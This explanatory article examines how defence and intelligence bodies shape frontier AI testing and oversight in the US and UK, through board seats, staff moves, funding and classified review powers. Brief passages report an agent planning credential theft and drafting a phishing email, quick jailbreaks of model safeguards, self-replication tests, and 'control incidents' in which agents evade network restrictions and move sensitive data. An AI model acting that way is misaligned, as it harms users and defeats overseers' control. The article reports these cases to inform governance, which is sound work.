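# How national security institutions influence frontier AI safety governance

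## The bodies that oversee frontier AI and the security agencies around them

National security institutions are a state's defence ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the central offices that coordinate them. Since 2023, several of them have helped decide how governments and companies check the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for danger, what the public learns about the results, and who learns them first. Security officials sit on advisory boards, and some former officials have gone on to lead the bodies that test these systems. Defence budgets also provide some of the field's funding. In the United States, the head of one intelligence agency decides which systems the government asks to examine before release.

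People disagree about whether this arrangement is good. Supporters point out that security agencies know things about cyber-attacks and biological weapons that nobody else does. Critics worry about secrecy and about overseers adopting the agencies' view of the technology. The links between overseers and agencies are often easy to document, but most of the disagreement is about their effects, which are much harder to show. Most known cases come from the United States and the United Kingdom.

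### Frontier models and how outsiders test them

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes instead of one. Nobody can list in advance everything a new frontier model might help a user do, so somebody has to test it.

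Officials define frontier AI in different ways. In its first months, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) chose which models to test by roughly estimating their risk, based on the computing power used in training and how accessible the models were likely to be. Under US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, a "covered frontier model" is one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot work out for themselves which models qualify.

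In pre-release testing, outsiders examine a model before the developer makes it generally available. The AI Safety Institute described four techniques. The simplest is to put the same set of questions to several models. Accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts probe what a model can do and try to break its safeguards. Simple prompts broke one model's safeguards immediately, and more elaborate methods took only a couple of hours. A human uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as web search. Agent evaluations test systems that plan and act for themselves, using tools such as a web browser. In one demonstration, the research group METR gave an agent a single instruction, to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent made a plan, researched the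 student and drafted an email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. These results are for models from 2023, which newer models have long since surpassed.

The institute stated that it would not designate any system as "safe" and that developers remained responsible for their own release decisions. It kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it planned to publish only a selection of results, withholding proprietary, sensitive and national security information. Outsiders therefore see only part of the institute's work, even when no intelligence agency has asked it to withhold anything.

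### Three kinds of oversight body

An oversight body is any body that tests or reviews frontier models or sets safety conditions for them. These bodies include government institutes, company board committees and outside evaluators, and they differ greatly in what they can make a developer do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has technical staff and official standing but almost no legal power. Ministers wrote in its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that it was "not a regulator", and it cannot compel developers to give it access to their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes this access as dependent on developers' goodwill and cites a case in which goodwill was not enough. In September 2026,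 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The government's response has been mixed. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that ministers had tabled a clause giving them very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems. In December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain might lose access to technology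 developed overseas if it legislated alone. The two positions are compatible in principle, since ministers could have the power to inspect companies without being required to test every model before release.

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that writes technical standards. The centre's official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives its current name. CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may put national security at risk. It develops its methods and carries out some of its assessments with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. It is also tasked with guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. ETCentric's *Safety Institute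 Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying of AI, "We're not going to regulate it," when he introduced the centre in its previous form.

An institute without compulsory powers may still belong to a government that has them. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, reports that the US administration required Anthropic, a leading AI developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In Europe, the EU AI Office both tests models and enforces the EU's AI Act. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of the world's institutes by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, found no other institute with regulatory powers.

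Company board committees, by contrast, have no public authority but can stop a release. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. Such a committee can demand internal documents that a government institute would have to request. However, its authority comes from the company's own governing arrangements and covers only that company, so a rival can still release a comparable model.

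Outside evaluators cannot compel developers to cooperate, so they see only what a developer agrees to show, on terms the two negotiate. The best-known evaluator, METR, was called ARC Evals when it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic before the 2023 safety summit to test, before release, whether their systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers. These centres work under contract to the Defense Department, however, so they would still depend on it.

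### The security institutions

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) matter more than the other agencies because each collects signals intelligence and also protects networks. Collecting signals intelligence means intercepting and decoding foreign communications. The NSA (2026) lists both signals intelligence and "cybersecurity products and services" when describing itself. At GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre handles network protection.

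This combination of defensive and intelligence duties directly affects AI testing. If a new model finds an unknown flaw in common software, a defender wants the manufacturer told at once so that it can repair the flaw. An intelligence collector may see a way into a foreign target that works only until the flaw is repaired. An agency with both duties has to weigh these competing interests, usually in private. Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of this is evidence that the NSA or GCHQ has ever distorted a test of a model to suit its intelligence work.

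Defence ministries both buy AI and supply technical expertise. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence, became a partner of UK AISI in assessing the risks of frontier models, as the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Domestic security services such as Britain's MI5 watch for people who might misuse AI. MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, has spoken of rogue actors' interest in AI for reconnaissance and for biological weapons. Coordinating offices above the agencies, such as the US National Security Council and the UK's national security advisers, brief the head of government and settle disputes between departments.

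Several civilian bodies work so closely with these institutions that they are easily mistaken for them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defends civilian government networks. In Britain, the Home Office, which deals with crime, runs a joint team with UK AISI on criminal misuse. NIST, which houses CAISI, is also a civilian agency, so the Defense Department's work with CAISI counts as a tie between a security institution and an oversight body.

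### From taskforce to accord, 2023 to 2026

The oversight bodies are young, and they have changed their names often enough to confuse anyone reading documents from different years.

- April 2023: The UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that it had £100 million behind it.
- 7 September 2023: The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, to stress its role in evaluating risk.
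- November 2023: At a summit at Bletchley Park, ministers launched the AI Safety Institute as the taskforce's successor. The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, in the same year.
- February 2024: The British AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun testing models before deployment.
- August 2024: The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, its first with developers, according to a wiki entry, the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.
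- 14 February 2025: The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that NIST (2025) described to its advisers as "transforming" the institute.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary, classified route for government review of new models.
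- 29 September 2026: AI companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. An executive order of the same day told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI, the law firm Arnold & Porter explained that November, and CAISI accordingly turned into CAISSI. The standards agency revised its general page on the technology, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a day later.
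- 12 October 2026: British ministers confirmed that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: The Commons committee published its list of ten gaps and called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

Both institutes originally had "safety" in their names and lost it within five months of each other. The new names came with at least a partial change of remit, but a name is weak evidence of the work an institute does.

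### Safety and security

Safety, as defined here, covers harm from any cause, including accidents. Security is the part of safety that deals with adversaries, who intend harm and adapt when the defender responds. An AI agent that accidentally deletes patient records while tidying a hospital's files has caused a safety failure but not a security failure. If a gang uses a model to break into the hospital's network, that is a matter of both safety and security.

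Not everyone uses the terms this way. The Congressional Research Service gives encoding "alignment with human values" as its example of AI safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyber-attacks as its example of AI security. In that usage, the two are separate but related fields, and a government can move from one to the other. Readers comparing official documents therefore need to check which sense each one uses.

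The distinction matters most for publication. A full public account of an accident generally helps other developers avoid repeating it, but a full account of an exploitable weakness also helps attackers. Security officials therefore have a legitimate reason for secrecy that accident investigators mostly lack, and a body that focuses on adversaries will probably publish less, whoever sits on its board.

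In practice, institutions work on both safety and security. The British institute's founding paper placed both in scope, and its early priorities ranged from weapons and cyber-crime to bias and loss of control, meaning that human overseers can no longer constrain a system. After it was renamed the AI Security Institute, it still listed research on alignment (whether systems behave as intended) and on controlling systems that do not. In November 2026 it issued a warning that applies to accidents as much as attacks. It said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

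Security agencies have also begun to address AI accidents. In October 2026 the NSA, CAISSI and other agencies issued joint guidance on "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions outside the user's intent. Their examples include agents that get round network restrictions or move sensitive data where it should not go. Such incidents can happen without an adversary, but the damage looks much like that of a cyber-attack, which may be why an agency with long experience of intrusions took an interest.

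### Tie, influence and capture

A tie is a documented link between a security institution and an oversight body, such as a seat, a former post, a contract or a legal power. Influence is the difference a tie makes to what the oversight body does. Capture is influence that turns a public body away from the public interest and towards the interests of the influencing party. Records can establish a tie, but a finding of influence is a claim about cause and effect, and a finding of capture also involves a judgment about what the public interest required.

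Two hypothetical government institutes, A and B, publish the same plan to devote most of their testing over the next two years to cyber-attacks. Each has a serving intelligence official on its advisory board. At institute A, the official asked for the programme because their agency wanted early warning of new hacking tools, and the director dropped a study of AI and mental health to make room for it. At institute B, the staff scored a dozen risks by severity and by how well they could measure them. Cyber-attacks scored highest, and the official heard about the decision afterwards.

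The two published plans might be identical. A plan gives reasons for a choice but seldom describes how it came to be made, and the reasons are equally good in both cases. The director of institute A could have been honest, since the official's argument may have been persuasive and the staff then wrote it up on its merits. The request may have been a remark after a meeting or part of a classified briefing. The agency and the staff of institute B also study the same models, so what an agency wants will often match what an honest analysis recommends.

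Internal evidence of how the plans were made could separate the two cases. Institute B should have dated scoring sheets from before the official knew of the programme, while institute A should have an abandoned study and no analysis that explains why it was abandoned. Staff and officials could also testify. If the agency later lost interest in hacking tools and institute A's programme shrank with no change in the risk, the tie would look important. A comparison with institutes that face the same models but have no intelligence official on the board would also help, although differences between countries in budgets and access to models make the result harder to interpret. An institute that has published a finding against an agency's wishes has shown that it can refuse the agency, at least on that occasion.

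Most of these checks would miss the influence at institute C, where nobody asks for anything. The staff know who sits on the board and expect a cyber programme to be well received when the budget is discussed, so they score the cyber risks a little too high. The tie has affected their scores even though, as at institute B, they filled in the scoring sheets before any conversation with the official. Probably only a comparison with other institutes or a candid member of staff would reveal this.

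Nothing so far shows that institute A is captured. The agency may have known of a threat that the staff could not see, in which case the public gained from the request. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued similarly in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. The case for calling the institute captured would be strong if it discovered that a model could break into a common operating system and kept this from the manufacturer so that the agency could exploit the flaw. Even then, someone could still argue that the intelligence benefited the public more than fixing the flaw would have.

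The renaming of the British institute could reflect either an outside request or a long-standing internal priority. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said on the day that its focus "from the start has been on security", while the UK government presented closer work with the national security community as part of a reset.

Security institutions can acquire influence over oversight bodies through four channels. Board seats let their officials advise an oversight body before it settles its plans; the director of GCHQ joined the British taskforce's advisory board in 2023. Staff who change employers bring their habits of thought and contacts with them, as when Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, became interim director of UK AISI. Budgets, grants and contracts can steer research without anyone issuing an instruction. Legal authority combined with secrecy is the most direct of the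 four. Under the 2026 order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects to this arrangement because nobody outside can catch a mistake.

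## Security officials on advisory and governing boards

Most organisations announce who joins their boards, so board seats are the easiest of these channels to document. The power of board members varies widely. Some only give advice, which the organisation's leaders can ignore. Some vote on decisions such as whether to release a model. Others help choose the organisation's leaders and sometimes remove them.

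### How a seat can shape decisions

Advisers have no vote, but they can affect what a board discusses. If the head of an intelligence agency asks for an hour on AI-assisted hacking, the chair will probably agree, and some other subject will get less time.

Security officials also have information that other members lack. Suppose an official tells a board that a hostile state is already misusing a certain kind of model, but cannot reveal the evidence. The academics on the board have no way to check this, and most would hesitate to disregard it. The warning may be correct, but the official's advice now carries almost as much weight as an instruction. Officials also gain information by serving on a board. They may see an organisation's plans and early test results long before the public does, and an agency could value that access more than the chance to give advice.

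A committee seat with approval power can have much of its effect before any vote, because engineers who expect the committee to ask about cyber safeguards will work on them early. Choosing directors for their interest in national security takes longer to have an effect but influences more decisions, since those directors may vote on many questions that the people who chose them never hear about.

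Well-known members also lend a body their reputation. When the British government named its AI taskforce's advisory board in 2023, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, called the appointments a "huge vote of confidence in our status as a flagbearer for AI safety", according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. The government gained this benefit as soon as it announced the board, regardless of the board's later work.

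### The British taskforce's board

The Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, announced seven board members on 7 September 2023. Three were serving security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security.

The other four were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had led a team at OpenAI; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges; and Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the coming AI summit. The taskforce promised to name more members later. None of the first seven came from a civil liberties group or a trade union. That same week, the Trades Union Congress launched its own AI taskforce to press for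 laws protecting workers.

All seven board members were advisers. In its note on the Frontier AI Taskforce, the trade association techUK described their job as sharing "evidence-based advice in their respective areas of expertise". The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, reported to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the department's most senior civil servant was accountable for the money. The board therefore had no evident formal control over the taskforce's plans, budget or staff. In its first progress report, the taskforce gave the board no voting rights or meeting timetable. If the board kept minutes, they do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how often it met or what it recommended.

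The taskforce's choice of subjects is the best argument that the officials had influence. Its progress report used cyber-attacks and biological threats, which security agencies work on, as its examples of frontier risk. But the report also gave these risks as the reason for inviting security officials, which would mean that the interest came before the appointments. Hogarth's views before he became chair also suggest this. He had written that it would probably take "a major misuse event" to wake governments up to the dangers of AI.

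The taskforce had also chosen its first partners by the time it announced the board. They included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation whose founders were to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. An intelligence agency would not obviously ask for social evaluations, and a taskforce with no security officials on its board might well have drawn up the same programme.

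Another British board from the same period left a much better record. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which advised the government on how public bodies use data and algorithms, published minutes of its advisory board's meetings, with the names of those who attended. According to the minutes of one meeting in 2023, members warned that the term "AI safety" was ambiguous, and staff replied that, for the taskforce and the summit, "safety" meant long-term frontier risks. A record of even one such exchange on the taskforce's board would be useful evidence.

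The government closed the centre's board on 9 September 2023, two days after announcing the taskforce's board. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reported one former member's complaint that the taskforce was "very focused on generative AI and longer-term national security issues", while the centre had dealt with tools already in use. Neil Lawrence, the interim chair, had "strong suspicions" about the closure. The department replied that members had served fixed terms and that it now wanted to consult a broader group of experts.

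No public evidence connects the three security officials with the decision to close the old board, though the timing is consistent with security concerns pushing everyday ones aside. Members of the board had heard around August that it would close. A former senior official told The Record that ministers had also been losing interest in the centre for years, as one prime minister followed another.

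The taskforce lasted only about eight more weeks before the AI Safety Institute replaced it. The officials may have kept advising the institute, or may just have phoned its staff, which did not require seats. The seats show that the heads of the taskforce wanted a close relationship with the security agencies, but they are weak evidence that the agencies changed what the taskforce did.

### The commission that had to open its meetings

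Outsiders know more about the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, largely because a privacy group sued it. Congress created the commission in 2018 to consider how AI could "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States", according to the law as quoted by Law & Crime. Its 15 members had an advisory role, making recommendations to Congress and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it and so helped recommend what the armed forces should do about technology. Influence could therefore run from industry to the security institutions as well as the other way.

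According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the commission worked largely in secret for its first year and held none of its plenary or working group meetings in public. EPIC began asking for records and access to meetings in February 2019 and sued that September. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) relied mainly on two easily confused statutes.

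The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents that a federal agency already holds. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings in advance, let the public attend and make their records available, without waiting for a request. Judge Trevor McFadden explained the difference in *EPIC v AI Commission* (2020) by calling the first law backward-looking and the second forward-looking.

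McFadden had already ruled in December 2019 that the commission was an agency and had to answer requests for documents, according to EPIC's *VICTORY* (2019). The remaining dispute was whether it could also be an advisory committee. In June 2020 he decided that it could, writing that "No rule of law forced Congress to choose just one." Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported that the meetings had to be public because the commission's members were not federal employees. The two sides settled in July 2021. By then, according to EPIC (2021), the case had forced the commission to hold public meetings. The litigation did not test whether this openness changed the commission's recommendations.

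The committee law also requires a committee's membership to be fairly balanced among points of view, given the work the committee has to do. A body that advises on military AI can therefore have many military members, and people can easily disagree about what counts as fairly balanced.

The law's exemptions matter a great deal for security work. The law does not cover committees made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees. It exempts Central Intelligence Agency committees, and the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the White House task force on AI, can exempt that office's committees on national security grounds. Any agency can close the part of a meeting that deals with classified material.

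The public has no right to attend when three intelligence officials meet as a group to advise an American agency, but the law may require open meetings if the agency adds an outside professor. Under these rules, the British taskforce's board, which included Bengio and other outsiders, would probably have had to publish its records. An agency that wants privacy therefore has a reason to consult only officials, which leaves out the people most likely to disagree with them.

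Where no advisory committee exists, outsiders have to rely on requests for documents. In September 2026, the campaign group Protect Democracy sued several government bodies, including the Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau, under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) concerns the executive branch's actions on frontier models, including Executive Order 14409. Such requests can produce documents, but they do not let outsiders be present while officials make decisions.

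### Advisers whom a department can dismiss

The US Department of Homeland Security set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in 2024. After the change of president, the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees on 20 January 2025, citing "the misuse of resources" and the need to put national security first, Reuters reported. In March, the department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board itself, along with several other committees, under an executive order on shrinking the bureaucracy.

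The dismissals drew objections from people who accepted that a president may choose advisers. In a letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem, a senator on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the move "brash and shortsighted" because no qualified replacements were ready. A former adviser to the department predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear.

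That prediction applies as much to people who keep their seats as to those who lose them. An adviser who knows that the secretary can end the whole committee has a reason to avoid unwelcome subjects. The risk of removal also limits what an advisory seat can do for a security agency. The director of GCHQ sat on the British taskforce's board at the government's invitation, which ministers could have withdrawn. But the director would still have run GCHQ and had the same access to ministers, while an academic who lost a seat might have had no other way to reach them.

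### OpenAI's safety committee

Advisory committee law does not apply to the boards of private companies, and some board members have stronger powers than any government adviser described so far. OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) announced that the committee would make recommendations to the full board within 90 days. In June, Paul Nakasone joined the board and the committee. He is a retired general who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's operations in computer networks.

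Nakasone's role changed from advising to approving that September, when the committee gained the power to delay releases. The committee had six members, including Nakasone, when Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, joined it, according to OpenAI's list. By November 2025, Kolter was chair and the committee had four members, still including Nakasone, according to Fortune (2025). If the committee decides by majority, Nakasone still cannot delay a release alone, but he needs fewer colleagues to agree with him.

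In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, added Paul Christiano to the committee, bringing it to five members if nobody had left. Christiano, one of the seven original members of the British taskforce's board, remained a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he agreed to recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations. The Foundation cited his work on models' "national security implications" as a qualification. However, CAISI is a civilian centre, so Nakasone is the only member known to have led a security institution.

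A former head of the NSA is useful on such a board because foreign intelligence services would like to steal a leading company's models, and few people know more about how they might try. OpenAI (2024) described Nakasone as a leading expert in cybersecurity when it appointed him. Critics can reasonably ask whether somebody who spent a career in the military would recognise every risk of military or intelligence use, or would press the company hard about those risks. There is no public record of the committee's votes that would settle the question. According to Inside Philanthropy, the committee can also require fixes before a model is released, but outsiders do not know whether Nakasone has ever asked for one.

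Companies can also get security advice from people who don't sit on any board. In November 2026, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former US Army secretary, as senior counsellor for national security modernisation. Part of his job is to help the company's teams understand what security institutions need. He has no vote on releases, but he will work with staff far more often than a board committee is likely to meet, and that contact could matter more than a vote.

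### Anthropic's council and its trust

Anthropic has security figures in two bodies with very different powers. In August 2025 it created a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven former senators and senior officials, including Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary, and Jon Tester, a former senator (CDO Magazine, 2025). Anthropic (2025) asked the council to find valuable uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, strengthen partnerships with government, and support standards for responsible use in national security. Only the work on standards comes close to oversight. The rest resembles what any large supplier asks of well-connected advisers, so the council's membership is little evidence of how Anthropic judges whether a model is safe.

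Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power because its trustees hold a special class of share that lets them elect company directors but carries no right to profits. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that after the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors. General shareholders elect the other three, and the company's founders hold 50.1% of that vote. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on decisions about AI's risks.

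Richard Fontaine is the trustee with the clearest background in security. He runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and previously worked at the National Security Council and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic gave this experience as the reason for choosing him. By October 2026, one of the five places was empty and the other trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Two of the four trustees therefore have experience of advising on defence, although only Fontaine's career centres on it.

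Fontaine would need several steps to change a decision about a model. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and if they choose directors the same way, he would have to persuade two of the other three trustees. The director they elected would then have one of seven votes on the board. The trust has the right to choose a majority of the board, but vacancies weaken its position. In October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the chief executive could break a tie.

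The trust may also have more direct powers. The company must notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block major decisions under rules that the company had not disclosed. The trustees have some protection against pressure from the company because they hold no shares in it and, as Anthropic explained when Bernanke joined, are paid only for their time. These rules separate the trustees from investors and managers, but not specifically from former colleagues in government.

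Security officials in these seats do not always bring a company into line with the Pentagon. Anthropic had former defence and intelligence leaders on its council and Fontaine among its trustees, but it still ended up in court against the Defense Department. The department had barred the company from military contracts, and a federal appeals court upheld the ban in September 2026, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Emails released in court show that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael, argued over the company's guardrails, according to Constantin's *Anthropic* (2026).

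These advisers may have had some effect despite the dispute. Without them, Anthropic might have taken a harder line, or the dispute might have started sooner. Former officials may also disagree with the current leaders of their old departments, particularly after a change of president. A company can recruit many former officials and learn a great deal about how the Pentagon works without sharing its goals.

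## People who move between security agencies, AI companies and oversight bodies

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the organisations those posts deal with. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Defense Industry’s Revolving Door* points out that some of these people later move back. Someone who leaves a security agency to work full time at an oversight body makes decisions there every day, while an adviser may see its staff a few times a year. The new employee brings habits and contacts from the old job, and perhaps hopes for the next one.

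Most research on the subject concerns officials who leave a regulator for a company it regulates. In frontier AI, people also move between security agencies and oversight bodies, which are often part of the same government.

### How a career can affect decisions

An official who hopes for a job may go easy on the likely employer. If this happens, the leniency should favour particular organisations, appear before the official moves, and increase when those organisations are recruiting. It should be absent among officials who plan to stay.

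People can share an agency's outlook without having struck any bargain with it. Somebody who has spent twenty years in an intelligence agency may consider foreign hackers the obvious danger and biased hiring software a minor one. In that case the old job matters more than the next one, so the effect should persist even if the person has no chance of going back. An article in ProMarket calls this "cultural capture" and suggests an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Of the SEC enforcement lawyers whom its author identified in 2019, only five had ever represented shareholders in private lawsuits, although the SEC's leaders call such lawsuits an essential supplement to their own work.

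Personal networks have influence because they give people access to each other. A newcomer who knows whom to call can get an answer quickly, and former colleagues can reach the newcomer just as easily. These effects should be limited to the people the newcomer knows, and should fade as those people retire or change jobs.

Finally, people bring their expertise with them. A former intelligence officer may design a better hacking test because they know how real intrusions work. This expertise should improve their work in general, including findings that their old employer would rather not hear. Ambitious officials also have a reason to be tough, because a reputation for skill makes them more employable.

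One person can bring a shared outlook, a useful network and expertise, and the effects of these overlap. If an oversight body does more cyber testing after an intelligence official arrives, any of the three could explain the change equally well. Evidence can distinguish between them only where they predict different things, such as who benefits from a decision or when the change begins.

### What studies of other agencies found

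The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, produced the best count of people leaving the Pentagon for its suppliers. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched the Defense Department's personnel records with tax data and the records of 14 large contractors. In 2019 those contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition (purchasing) officials who had left the department since 2014, including 315 at Raytheon. About 94% of the 1,718 had worked in acquisition.

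Although the total is large, fewer than 2% of the more than 100,000 such officials who left in those years were working for these contractors. GAO found 1,149 former officials at the ten companies that supplied personnel data, but the companies themselves counted only 816. AI companies' disclosures of their security hires would probably have similar gaps.

American law permanently bars former officials from representing a new employer to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a substantial personal part. Senior officials must also wait a year after leaving before lobbying their old agency. But the criminal law lets former officials advise their new employers behind the scenes, provided they share no confidential information. GAO did not try to measure whether the hires changed any contract, so its figures show that ties exist but not whether they led to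 influence.

The clearest evidence of favours to future employers comes from patent examiners. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines about a million US patent applications and the examiners who decided them. Many examiners leave to join law firms that file patents for clients and pay much better. Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, which means the grant rate was roughly 8 to 12 percentage points higher.

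The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. A simpler comparison would prove little, because good firms might both file good applications and attract examiners. Examiners were also more lenient towards other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, which suggests that they were trying to improve their chances with several possible employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations, so the leniency probably let weaker inventions through. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that a tacit understanding would produce the same figures without an explicit deal.

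The evidence on financial regulators is quite different. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases. About 31% of them left for private law firms. In cases that involved damages, these lawyers won larger sums than their colleagues, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been currying favour. The results were toughest for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Damages were 28% higher for those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for such work than for those who joined a mid-ranked firm. Those firms seem to have wanted lawyers who had shown they could win.

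However, enforcement was weaker on some measures when lawyers who later joined the specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or went to firms with many former SEC staff. Personal networks should matter most in these cases. deHaan and colleagues also had no data on investigations that the SEC dropped before filing charges, where a favour would be easiest to hide.

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used about 35,000 online CVs of current and former bank regulators and found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, fewer should have left at those times. They prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which regulators learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge. This is also a problem, because it gives regulators a reason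 to favour complicated rules. They call their evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent", since total flows of workers could conceal favours in individual cases.

Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, also describe the research on SEC staff as inconclusive. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues in *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* that quantitative studies may miss subtle effects altogether. This is a fair warning, but if an effect is too subtle for any study to detect, nobody can show that it is large.

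The difference between patents and finance probably exists because favours are easier to grant when one person has discretion and nobody checks the result closely. A junior patent examiner makes many small decisions, which a busy supervisor usually approves. An SEC lawyer works on a few public cases, where opponents, judges and future employers can all see the quality of the work.

### What carries over to AI testing

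Some of the conditions behind the patent results also exist in AI testing. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government tester can easily guess which ones might offer the next job, and they can pay far more than the civil service. Much of the testing is confidential, so an outsider could not tell if a tester stopped probing a model's safeguards a day early.

Researchers could not easily repeat the patent study for AI testing. UK AISI had tested a little over 30 models by the end of 2025, and no government assigns models to testers at random. Testers write up their results in teams. The institute does not pass or fail models, so researchers would have no equivalent of granted patents to count.

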